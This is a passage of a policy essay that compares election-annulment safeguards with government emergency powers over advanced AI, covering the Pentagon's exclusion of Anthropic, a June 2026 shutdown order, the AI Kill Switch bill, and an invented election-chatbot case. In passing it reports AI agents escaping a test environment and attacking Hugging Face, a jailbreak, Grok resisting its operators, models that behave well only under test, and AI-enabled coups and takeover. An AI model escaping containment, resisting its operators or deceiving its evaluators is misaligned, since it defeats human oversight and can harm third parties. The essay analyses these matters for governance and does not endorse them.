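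The formula fails when the person estimating *p* gains from the intervention. Suppose decisive manipulation happens in 20% of elections with a suspicious surge. An independent agency raises the alarm in 90% of the cases where it happened and in 10% of those where it did not. After such an alarm, *p* is about 69%. An agency that wants the winner removed also raises the alarm in 90% of the real cases, but does so in 60% of the others. After its alarm, *p* is about 27%, even if its report is just as alarming.

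Requiring an agency to be more confident before it intervenes wouldn't prevent abuse, because an agency with a stake in the outcome can simply claim more confidence. A government can also mislead without saying anything false, by investigating only the candidates it fears. Judges should therefore give little weight to the agency's own certainty and ask how well its evidence holds up after an opponent has challenged it. They can't do that if the evidence is secret or the accused candidate is absent from the hearing.

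### Romania, 24 November to 21 December 2024

The first round of Romania's election took place 27 days before the president's term was due to end. A 14-day procedure would have finished within the term if it had begun when the Supreme Council of National Defence first announced its suspicions.

| Date | What happened | What a better procedure would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 November | Two candidates' complaints reached the Court; the defence council announced interference | The government publishes its papers; the Court notifies Georgescu, Lasconi and TikTok and orders TikTok to supply its records |
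| 2 December | The Court confirmed the first round | The Court confirms the vote count but keeps the campaign complaint open |
| 4–5 December | Iohannis declassified the papers; the Court put off new complaints | The candidates reply; the Court postpones the runoff before voting abroad begins |
| 6 December | The Court annulled the election | Experts begin checking the records |
| 12 December | | The Court gives a reasoned judgment |
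| 15 December | | The runoff takes place, if the first round stands |
| 21 December | Iohannis's term was due to end | A new president takes office, or rules for a caretaker apply |

By 12 December, the judges could have established who had received payments through TikTok, which videos lacked labels, and how much of the surge in views came before the vote. They could also have asked Georgescu to explain his budget of zero. The Venice Commission records that the complaints of 27 November alleged breaches of campaign finance rules and deception of voters, so the Court was already familiar with the subject.

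The judges could not have found out who was behind every campaign. The report that the National Liberal Party had paid for some of the influencers' videos appeared only around 20 December, and TikTok did not disclose the larger network of accounts until 2025. No expert could have counted the votes that changed, either. Suppose the judges had been 90% sure that there was a hidden paid campaign and thought it 40% likely that such a campaign, if it existed, had been decisive. Then *p* would have been 36%, above the 25% threshold for the week's delay but far below the 75% threshold for annulment.

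With those numbers, the runoff would have gone ahead with Georgescu on the ballot. Voters would have known about the payments, and prosecutors could have continued their work, but Romania might have elected a president whose supporters had broken the law to promote him. Anyone who finds that unacceptable is giving *M* a higher value, and should say why. If the records had shown that fake accounts produced most of the views before 24 November, the estimate of *p* would have risen, and annulment might have been justified.

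An annulment on 12 December would still have left Romania without an elected president on 21 December, because nine days is too short to register candidates, run a campaign and hold two rounds. Rules for a caretaker president needed to be in place beforehand, as did a power to postpone the runoff, which Romanian law did not clearly give the Court.

Even a late start would have left time for a hearing. If a fourteen-day hearing period had begun when the papers were declassified on 4 December, it would have ended on 18 December, and the runoff could have followed on Sunday 22 December. Iohannis would have stayed a week or two beyond the end of his term while officials confirmed the result, and Georgescu would have put his answer to the evidence on record before the judges ruled.

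## What emergency powers over advanced AI exist today?

Most of the powers that a government could use against an AI model or its developer come from laws written to deal with other things, such as embargoes, arms production and sabotaged computer parts. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which has rules for the models themselves.

| Power | Trigger | What the government must show | Duration | Review |
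|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Emergencies Act | The president declares an emergency, which the Act does not define | Which other statutes the president will use | One year, with unlimited renewals | Congress can vote to end it, but the president can veto that |
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | A declared emergency and a foreign interest in the transaction | As long as the emergency lasts | Federal courts |
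| US Defense Production Act | A national defence need | For priority orders, little beyond the president's judgement; for controlling a civilian market, scarcity too | Until the government withdraws the order | Federal courts |
| US supply-chain exclusion under a 2018 law | A risk that "any person" may manipulate an IT product | A written finding that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | No end date in Anthropic's case | One appeals court, if the supplier petitions within 60 days |
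| US supply-chain exclusion under section 3252, a military law | A risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | The same finding, plus an explanation to Congress of the alternatives considered | No end date in Anthropic's case | Federal courts |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission considers action necessary and appropriate | For safety fixes, a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk; for withdrawal, no separate threshold | No fixed limit | EU courts |
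| EU AI Act, manipulative systems | A system distorts people's behaviour by manipulation or deception | That it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Permanent ban | National courts |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | An event threatens serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | An urgent need that existing law may not meet | 30 days, or about a week if Parliament does not approve | Parliament and the courts |

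### American powers

Declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act lets the president use powers in other statutes, but the Act itself grants no power over AI. The main limits are therefore those in whichever statute the president invokes.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Biden used for the election-interference sanctions, would let a president stop an American company from paying for a Chinese model, because a foreign party has an interest in the transaction. It is much less suited to stopping an American developer from training its own model in Texas, because the threat has to come largely from abroad. The Act also exempts informational materials. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok, and an AI company could argue that it also covers a chatbot's answers.

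In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The administration had argued that the power to "regulate" imports included the power to tax them. The justices left the powers to block and prohibit transactions intact, so a president could still cut off dealings with a foreign developer. But a president would now find it much harder to argue that a general word such as "regulate" allows limits on the capabilities of American models.

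The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make companies put government orders first and lets officials demand information from industry. President Biden's 2023 order used the information power to make developers report very large training runs. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The Act is better suited to getting a product than to stopping one. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth suggested using it to make Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, supply its technology without the company's usage limits. It is doubtful that the Act goes that far, because federal rules usually let a supplier turn down a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

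Supply-chain exclusions remove a company's products from government systems and from work that contractors do for the government. They do not stop anyone else from using a model. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one publicly reported use of either statute, in September 2025, before Hegseth used them.

### Powers in the EU and Britain

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model itself. It can then request that the developer follow the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act requires a serious and substantiated concern before the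 Commission can request a safety fix, but not before it can request a withdrawal. The Commission would still have to act proportionately, so it could not easily request the withdrawal of a model that a fix would make safe.

The ban on manipulative systems has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines for breaking it since 2 August 2025. It covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The harm must also be significant. The ban probably doesn't cover a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate. It might cover a covert network of chatbots that misled voters, but a regulator would have to show that a changed vote is a significant harm, and that the system changed it or was likely to.

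Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the closest thing to a general emergency power that could apply to AI. Ministers may make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage, for example by disrupting communications. The regulations must be proportionate, and courts can strike them down. An AI system that was attacking hospitals would plainly qualify, but a model that might do so next year probably would not, because Parliament would still have time to pass an ordinary law.

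### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had dropped many of its usual limits for them, but its contracts still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept them. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

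The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and added that "this decision is final". The Department issued formal findings under both supply-chain statutes on 3 March and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

The Pentagon's case rests on Anthropic's control over Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company wanted a veto over military operations and could change how Claude behaved. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president,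 Nicolás Maduro. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. This worry is reasonable, because a commander cannot stop mid-operation to negotiate with a software company.

Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets and kill without human control, and that the people who wrote surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It said it could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government presented no evidence against this.

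The Pentagon's better argument concerned future versions of Claude. The military needs newer models, Anthropic trains them, and nobody can fully inspect what training has put into a model. But the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. So its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company.

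### Two statutes and two results

Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring one case there and another in California against the remaining measures.

On 27 August 2026, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) went almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had violated section 3252. On 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. A Democratic president appointed Lin and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but the split is not simply partisan, because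 a Republican president also appointed Henderson.

Part of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, and Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by publicly insisting on contract terms. The 2018 law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas and Rao read this as requiring no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, the narrower law.

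Henderson replied that because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, it should mean something similarly deceptive. She did not think it covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's record describes different threats.

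Henderson's reading seems better. Almost every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so if doing so openly counts as manipulation, almost every developer meets the trigger. The majority can fairly answer that a model that refuses an order in battle does the same damage whether or not its developer was honest about it. But the Pentagon can deal with a disclosed refusal by buying from another developer, whereas it needs an emergency power to deal with a hidden one.

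### How far the courts deferred

Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but she still checked its claims against the documents because "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". The entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. The Department's rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

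The appeals court in Washington deferred to the government earlier and more heavily. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered it. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judges Katsas and Rao asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

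The gap is widest on milder measures. Both statutes require a written finding that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available. Lin saw that finding in the file but no sign that anybody had considered an alternative, and the letters to Congress lacked the discussion that section 3252 requires. She pointed out that the Pentagon could have used its normal purchasing powers to drop Claude. The D.C. majority accepted that Hegseth wanted a "clean break" and not a slow, costly inquiry into each contractor's use of Claude. Checking hundreds of contractors during a war might well have been too slow. But if a wish to avoid delay and expense is enough, the requirement will almost never prevent an exclusion, since excluding a company is usually quicker than finding an alternative.

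The courts also disagreed about notice. The 2018 law lets an agency notify the supplier afterwards in urgent national security cases. The D.C. majority thought any mistake over notice was harmless, because the Department sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. Lin saw no urgency in the parallel case. She thought an earlier hearing could have mattered because Michael's memo rested on the basic misunderstanding that Anthropic could access Claude while the military was using it. By June, Hegseth would have had to reverse a public decision that he had called final.

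### What the courts made of motive

The judges in both cases reasoned from the same sequence of events. The D.C. majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long article calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Department kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. The judges concluded that the Department acted because of the refusal rather than the speech. They gave little weight to Hegseth's insults about "sanctimonious rhetoric", according to the passages reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

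Lin used this argument against the government. The two usage limits had also been in place for two years, during which the government had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

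Neither sequence settles whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its criticism, because the refusal and the best-known piece of criticism were the same public statement. The question is whether the Pentagon would have treated a company that refused in private the same way. The courts put the burden of proof on different sides. The Washington court required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin followed the rule that once speech is shown to be a substantial factor, the government must prove it would have acted the same way without it, and she found that the government had not proved this.

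Lin also had more evidence of punishment because her case covered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic. The ban would have applied to a military caterer that used Claude for its invoices. Government lawyers conceded that it had no legal basis, and *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records their assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work outside their military contracts. The D.C. judges reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law, which is much easier to defend as a security measure.

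Some of Lin's other evidence is harder to interpret. On 4 March, a day after the formal finding, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin took this as a sign that he did not really regard the company as a threat. The Pentagon could reply that it saw the contract terms as the threat, which a deal would have removed. But that is hard to reconcile with its claim to Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, since no deal could have prevented that. The Pentagon's account of the danger also changed, from Anthropic switching Claude off during an operation to Anthropic supplying a corrupted update.

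Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. The Pentagon can still end its contracts in the ordinary way, and the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's decision. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported.

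Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, when the full court had not yet announced a decision, that it would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Morse bases this on the court's reversal of rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflicting ruling in California make a rehearing more likely than usual.

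### Proposals for new powers

The Pentagon excluded a company for limiting its model. Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 would instead let governments stop a model that is too dangerous. Few of these are emergency powers in the strict sense, because they set a permanent threshold that applies whether or not there is a crisis.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to a Department of Energy testing programme, and would bar them from releasing a model without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Officials can easily check whether a model crosses the threshold by estimating the computation from the chips and time used. But the threshold is a poor measure of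 danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computation.

New York's legislature chose a trigger closer to the harm. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general would have had to enforce this in court, so a judge would have decided the case rather than the official who wanted to stop the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December only after agreeing to amendments that shifted it towards disclosure and incident reporting.

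The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, went furthest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Its main safeguard against cheating is a requirement that owners keep all but the smallest groups of advanced chips where inspectors can visit. This would also give inspectors enormous power over ordinary computing, and the case for accepting it depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

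The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This ban has a clearer end point than Anthropic's exclusion, but the statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree.

The Trump administration has opposed general rules on AI, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But it has also claimed wide power over a single company. Within one week in February 2026, Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security, then excluded the company as a danger to national security.

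## What do the election cases teach about emergency powers over advanced AI?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, three days after launch. This was the nearest thing yet to an emergency shutdown of advanced AI. Officials repeated several mistakes that Romania's Constitutional Court had made in December 2024.

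According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no details of the danger, which officials described only verbally. They had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the government never published the order or its legal basis. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after private negotiations. Maldonado (2026) objects in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that nobody outside the talks knows what triggered the order or what ended it. In August five senators asked for an unclassified answer, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

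The government's concern may still have been justified. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the jailbreak before the relaunch, so there was a problem to fix.

### The safeguards that carry over

The safeguards from the election cases protect people against officials who are mistaken or have something to gain, and those risks remain when the subject is a language model. The table applies the safeguards to the June order and to the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a large developer to restrict or shut down a model.

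| Safeguard | Election case | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger written in advance | Romania's judges relied on a broad clause about supervising elections | No published legal basis | Four kinds of incident, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown |
| Published evidence | Nobody could check the figure of 25,000 TikTok accounts | Verbal evidence, given to the company | A report to Congress, with no deadline |
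| Hearing | Georgescu had none | None before the order took effect | A petition within 48 hours after the order |
| Decision-maker who does not gain | Myanmar's generals received the powers they declared | An administration already in court against Anthropic | A cabinet member, who also decides the petition |
| Review within days | French judges annulled the TikTok block ten months after it ended | None | A federal appeals court, with no deadline |
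| Automatic expiry | Myanmar's emergency lasted four and a half years | None announced | None |
| Remedy matched to the defect | Germany reran the 2021 federal vote in 455 Berlin districts out of 2,256 | Every user lost both models | "Proportionate" action, which can be as narrow as suspending one account |

The bill is strongest on the trigger and the remedy. It is weak on review, because the order stays in force while the company appeals, and the petition counts as refused if the secretary doesn't answer it within five days. Election law could borrow the bill's rule that the company must preserve the model and its records, so that somebody can later check whether the order was right.

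Automatic expiry needs some adaptation for orders against AI models. In March 2019 the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes and set no end date. The planes returned 20 months later, once airlines had made the required repairs. An order that lapsed after a month would have let unrepaired planes fly again. So only the official's power to decide alone should expire automatically. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has proposed that a president's emergency declarations lapse after about 20 days unless Congress approves them. An order against an AI model could likewise lapse unless a court confirmed that the fault remained. The order should also name the repair that would end it.

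A law also has to prevent officials from reissuing an order that a court has cancelled. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that doing so did not breach the judge's injunction, as Perez recounts.

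### Where the comparison is weakest

In the election cases, the drastic remedy was annulment, which is irreversible because it discards votes, and a rerun is never quite the same election. With AI, the harm may be irreversible, while officials can lift a halt the following week. A state cannot recall a released pathogen, or a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone with the hardware can run) once somebody has published them. The threshold formula weighs a needless intervention against a missed one, so it requires much less proof for a short halt than for an annulment.

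But a halt can also do irreversible damage. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec dealt with a fire on a parked oil train and left the locomotive off, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died. Maldonado writes that hospitals were using Fable 5 when it went offline. An official who orders a halt therefore needs to know who depends on the model and whether they can switch to an earlier version.

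Courts mostly judge past events, but an emergency power over AI may have to be used before any harm occurs. Party bans are a better precedent for this than annulments, because judges in ban cases had to predict what a party could do. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required specific and weighty indications that a party could achieve its aims. For an AI model, the equivalent would be evidence that it can cause the harm and that somebody could realistically use it to do so. The Kill Switch bill doesn't allow officials to act on such evidence alone, because the secretary must find that an incident has occurred. If testers showed that a model gave reliable instructions for making a pathogen, officials would probably have to wait until somebody followed them.

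Licensing would reduce the need for such predictions in a crisis. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) contrasts emergency restrictions with approval regulation, in which a developer must satisfy a regulator before release, as aircraft makers do. The developer then bears the burden of proof, and the decision is made without the time pressure of an emergency. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing. California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor, recommends independent testing throughout training and deployment and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

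AI developers hold much of the evidence. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The Kenyan judges treated a refusal to produce records as evidence against whoever keeps them, and that rule would also suit AI developers. The EU's AI Act often relies on companies' own judgement instead. For example, it lets a business that uses a high-risk system decide whether the risk requires it to stop.

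Insiders could fill some of the gap. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* points out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, so an engineer who sees a dangerous but legal capability may have no protected way to report it. Governments can also deter companies from disclosing evidence that regulators need. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached its highest level of cyber risk, and that it had paused some work on the model. If regulators shut down every company that admitted such a doubt, fewer companies would admit one.

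Claims about AI models are easier to test than claims about election manipulation. Anyone with access can put the same request to two models, whereas nobody can rerun a voter's decision without the campaign. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak gave users anything they couldn't get elsewhere, and a neutral laboratory could probably have settled that within days. Officials who rely on assertion when they could run a test have less excuse than Romania's judges did. However, tests only cover situations that testers think of, and a model trained to behave well under examination might pass even if it would behave badly elsewhere.

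Users of a halted model may move to another. Maldonado notes that no American authority can recall an open-weight Chinese model, and would require the government to show that a capability isn't already available elsewhere before restricting an American model. That requirement seems right for a jailbreak that gets a model to find ordinary software flaws. It is too strict as a general rule, because a capability that takes an expert to extract from an open model is much more dangerous in an app with hundreds of millions of users. And if only one product has the fault, it is good that users can switch to another.

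A legal power would also be of limited use against the systems people fear most. Perez studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but something needed for it was missing, and in 506 that was legal authority. But among autonomous systems, legal authority was missing in only five of 35 cases, and in the rest nobody had the technical means. These figures depend on how two language models coded the incidents, and Perez's method counted harm from deepfakes as a legal gap by convention. Still, the pattern fits other work. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity fast enough, and that backup power might keep it running anyway. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*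 (2025) describes shutting down a system in known data centres as fairly simple, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

### Precaution against power

People who would act on weaker evidence fear that there may be no second chance. Governments could lose the ability to restrain AI once advanced chips have spread widely or somebody has released a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that researchers may be unable to tell when that point arrives, so governments should act early, while they can still easily keep their options open. If they wait for proof, it could come too late to be useful. Two weeks of hearings are reasonable for a disputed presidency, but too slow when 700 agents are in the middle of an attack. Aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause, and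 the American regulator's delay in being the last major one to do so reflects poorly on it. If a missed catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a needless halt, a 1% probability of catastrophe is enough to justify a halt under the threshold formula.

Their opponents answer that the official who wants to act also chooses the 99. Anyone who can invoke human extinction can justify almost any order on a 1% chance. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophe may normalize emergency powers before any emergency happens. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech. The June order came while the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models, and Fortune (2026) reported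 doubts about the administration's motive. The government published no evidence, so outsiders cannot check whether those doubts are fair.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the most serious version of this fear. People who want to seize power have always needed others to help them. AI that outperforms human experts could remove that need by letting a leader replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to the leader. Developers could also build in secret loyalties, and a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. In Seoul in December 2024, soldiers and police helped parliament end martial law by carrying out orders slowly, which obedient machines would not have done.

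A president could use emergency powers to order a model off the market and give the government exclusive access to it. After the June order, Mythos 5 returned first to about 100 vetted American institutions. This was a reasonable precaution for a model that is very good at hacking, but a would-be autocrat would want much the same arrangement with different institutions on the list.

Supporters of emergency powers can fairly reply that the paper lists leaders of AI companies, alongside heads of state, among the likeliest plotters. A government without power over those companies could not stop them. Officials can also act without a new statute, as the Commerce Department did when it had none written for AI, so passing one could narrow their discretion. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Chachko and Linos defend a test for emergency measures, provided that courts actively review them and they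 have clear end dates.

A new statute narrows discretion only if it replaces the older powers, and the Kill Switch bill leaves the export-control laws unchanged. Courts may also find it harder to restrain the executive when restraint matters most. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI argues that AI will widen presidential emergency powers and also let presidents control how every agency uses them. Asterisk advises writing AI laws on the assumption that one's allies will not always hold office.

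Anyone worried about runaway AI also has reason to care who controls it, because people who use AI to seize power could make a takeover by the AI itself more likely. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that anyone who seized power with AI would have to trust the AI to do it, with few people left to keep it in check. A misaligned system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, could then take power for itself.

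Both sides could accept a rule that ties the length of a halt to the strength of the evidence. An official with a credible but untested warning could stop a model for three days. To extend the halt, the official would have to convince a court with independently tested evidence. Urgency is a good reason to act before a hearing, but not to skip the hearing altogether. The halt should also apply to the government, which would need separate permission to keep using the model. State agencies use such models to find weaknesses in their own systems, so a court might have to allow named uses.

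### An invented case: the chatbot and the election

This case is invented. Three weeks before a parliamentary election, the interior minister of a country with 20 million voters receives a classified report about Wren, a chatbot with 9 million users. An informant inside the company says that Wren was secretly trained in a recent update to favour the main opposition party when users ask about prices or housing. The minister wants to shut Wren down until after the vote.

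The minister needs a law that covers this. The Kill Switch bill would fit badly, because it defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and here the company apparently intended it. But if parliament has already banned widely used AI systems from favouring a party during a campaign without telling users, the offence is concealing the bias, and a chatbot that openly supported the opposition would be as lawful as a partisan newspaper.

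Wren favours the government's rival, so the government would gain from a shutdown. The minister therefore hands the report to the independent electoral commission, which applies to a court. The court orders the company to preserve every version of Wren, its instructions and its training records.

The informant's word is not enough, and publishing it could expose the informant, but the claim can be tested. Two laboratories send Wren 5,000 questions about prices and housing policy, each in two forms that differ only in which party proposed the policy. Wren praises the policy 70% of the time when the opposition proposed it and 45% of the time when the government did. For the version of Wren before the update, the figures are 55% and 54%. Anyone with the questions and both versions of Wren can repeat the test. The company may answer that the slant was an accident, perhaps caused by unbalanced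 news articles in the training data. Intent matters for any penalty, but the slant needs repair either way because it misleads users.

The commission isn't asking anyone to cancel a result, so it doesn't have to count the votes Wren has changed, but the likely number affects which measures are proportionate. If a tenth of Wren's 9 million users ask about these subjects and one in a hundred of those changes their vote, Wren moves 9,000 votes. That could decide a close constituency, but it is a weak reason to block the tool for all its users for three weeks, when some of them use it to find out about the election.

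There are also milder measures. The company can restore the old version within a day and tell users what happened. If that takes longer than expected, it can block questions about parties in the meantime. The minister's request fails the last-resort rule, and the procedure might run as follows:

| Days before the vote | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 | The commission receives the report; the court orders the company to preserve its records |
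| 20–17 | The laboratories run their tests |
| 16 | The company and the parties receive the questions and results |
| 14 | The court hears the company, the commission and the parties |
| 13 | The court publishes the results and its reasons, and orders the company to restore the old version and inform users |
| 10 | A higher court decides any appeal |
| 0 | The order lapses when the polls close |

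A special advocate can challenge the informant's account, but the court bases its ruling on the tests. If the tests had found nothing, the court should have refused any order, however convinced the minister was. The informant might still have been right, for instance if Wren steered only certain users. The commission could then repeat the tests daily and ask volunteers to share their conversations, but it would have to accept that it might miss something.

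Suppose instead that the company cannot undo the update. It restores what it believes is the old version, but two days later the laboratories find the same slant. When it blocks political questions, Wren works its remarks into conversations about recipes. Perez records a similar, small-scale case from 2025, in which Grok resisted its operators' first attempts to stop its unprompted remarks about South Africa.

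With ten days left, the court can order the company to shut down the public app until the polls close because the milder measures have failed, though the evidence of steering is no stronger. The order should exempt a separate version of Wren that hospitals use for their records, if that version passes the same tests. It should also let the company reopen the app early if the laboratories find that the slant has gone. When the polls close, the order lapses even if the slant remains, since the election was the only reason for it. After that, the regulator has to use the ordinary penalties and has the usual time to prove its case.
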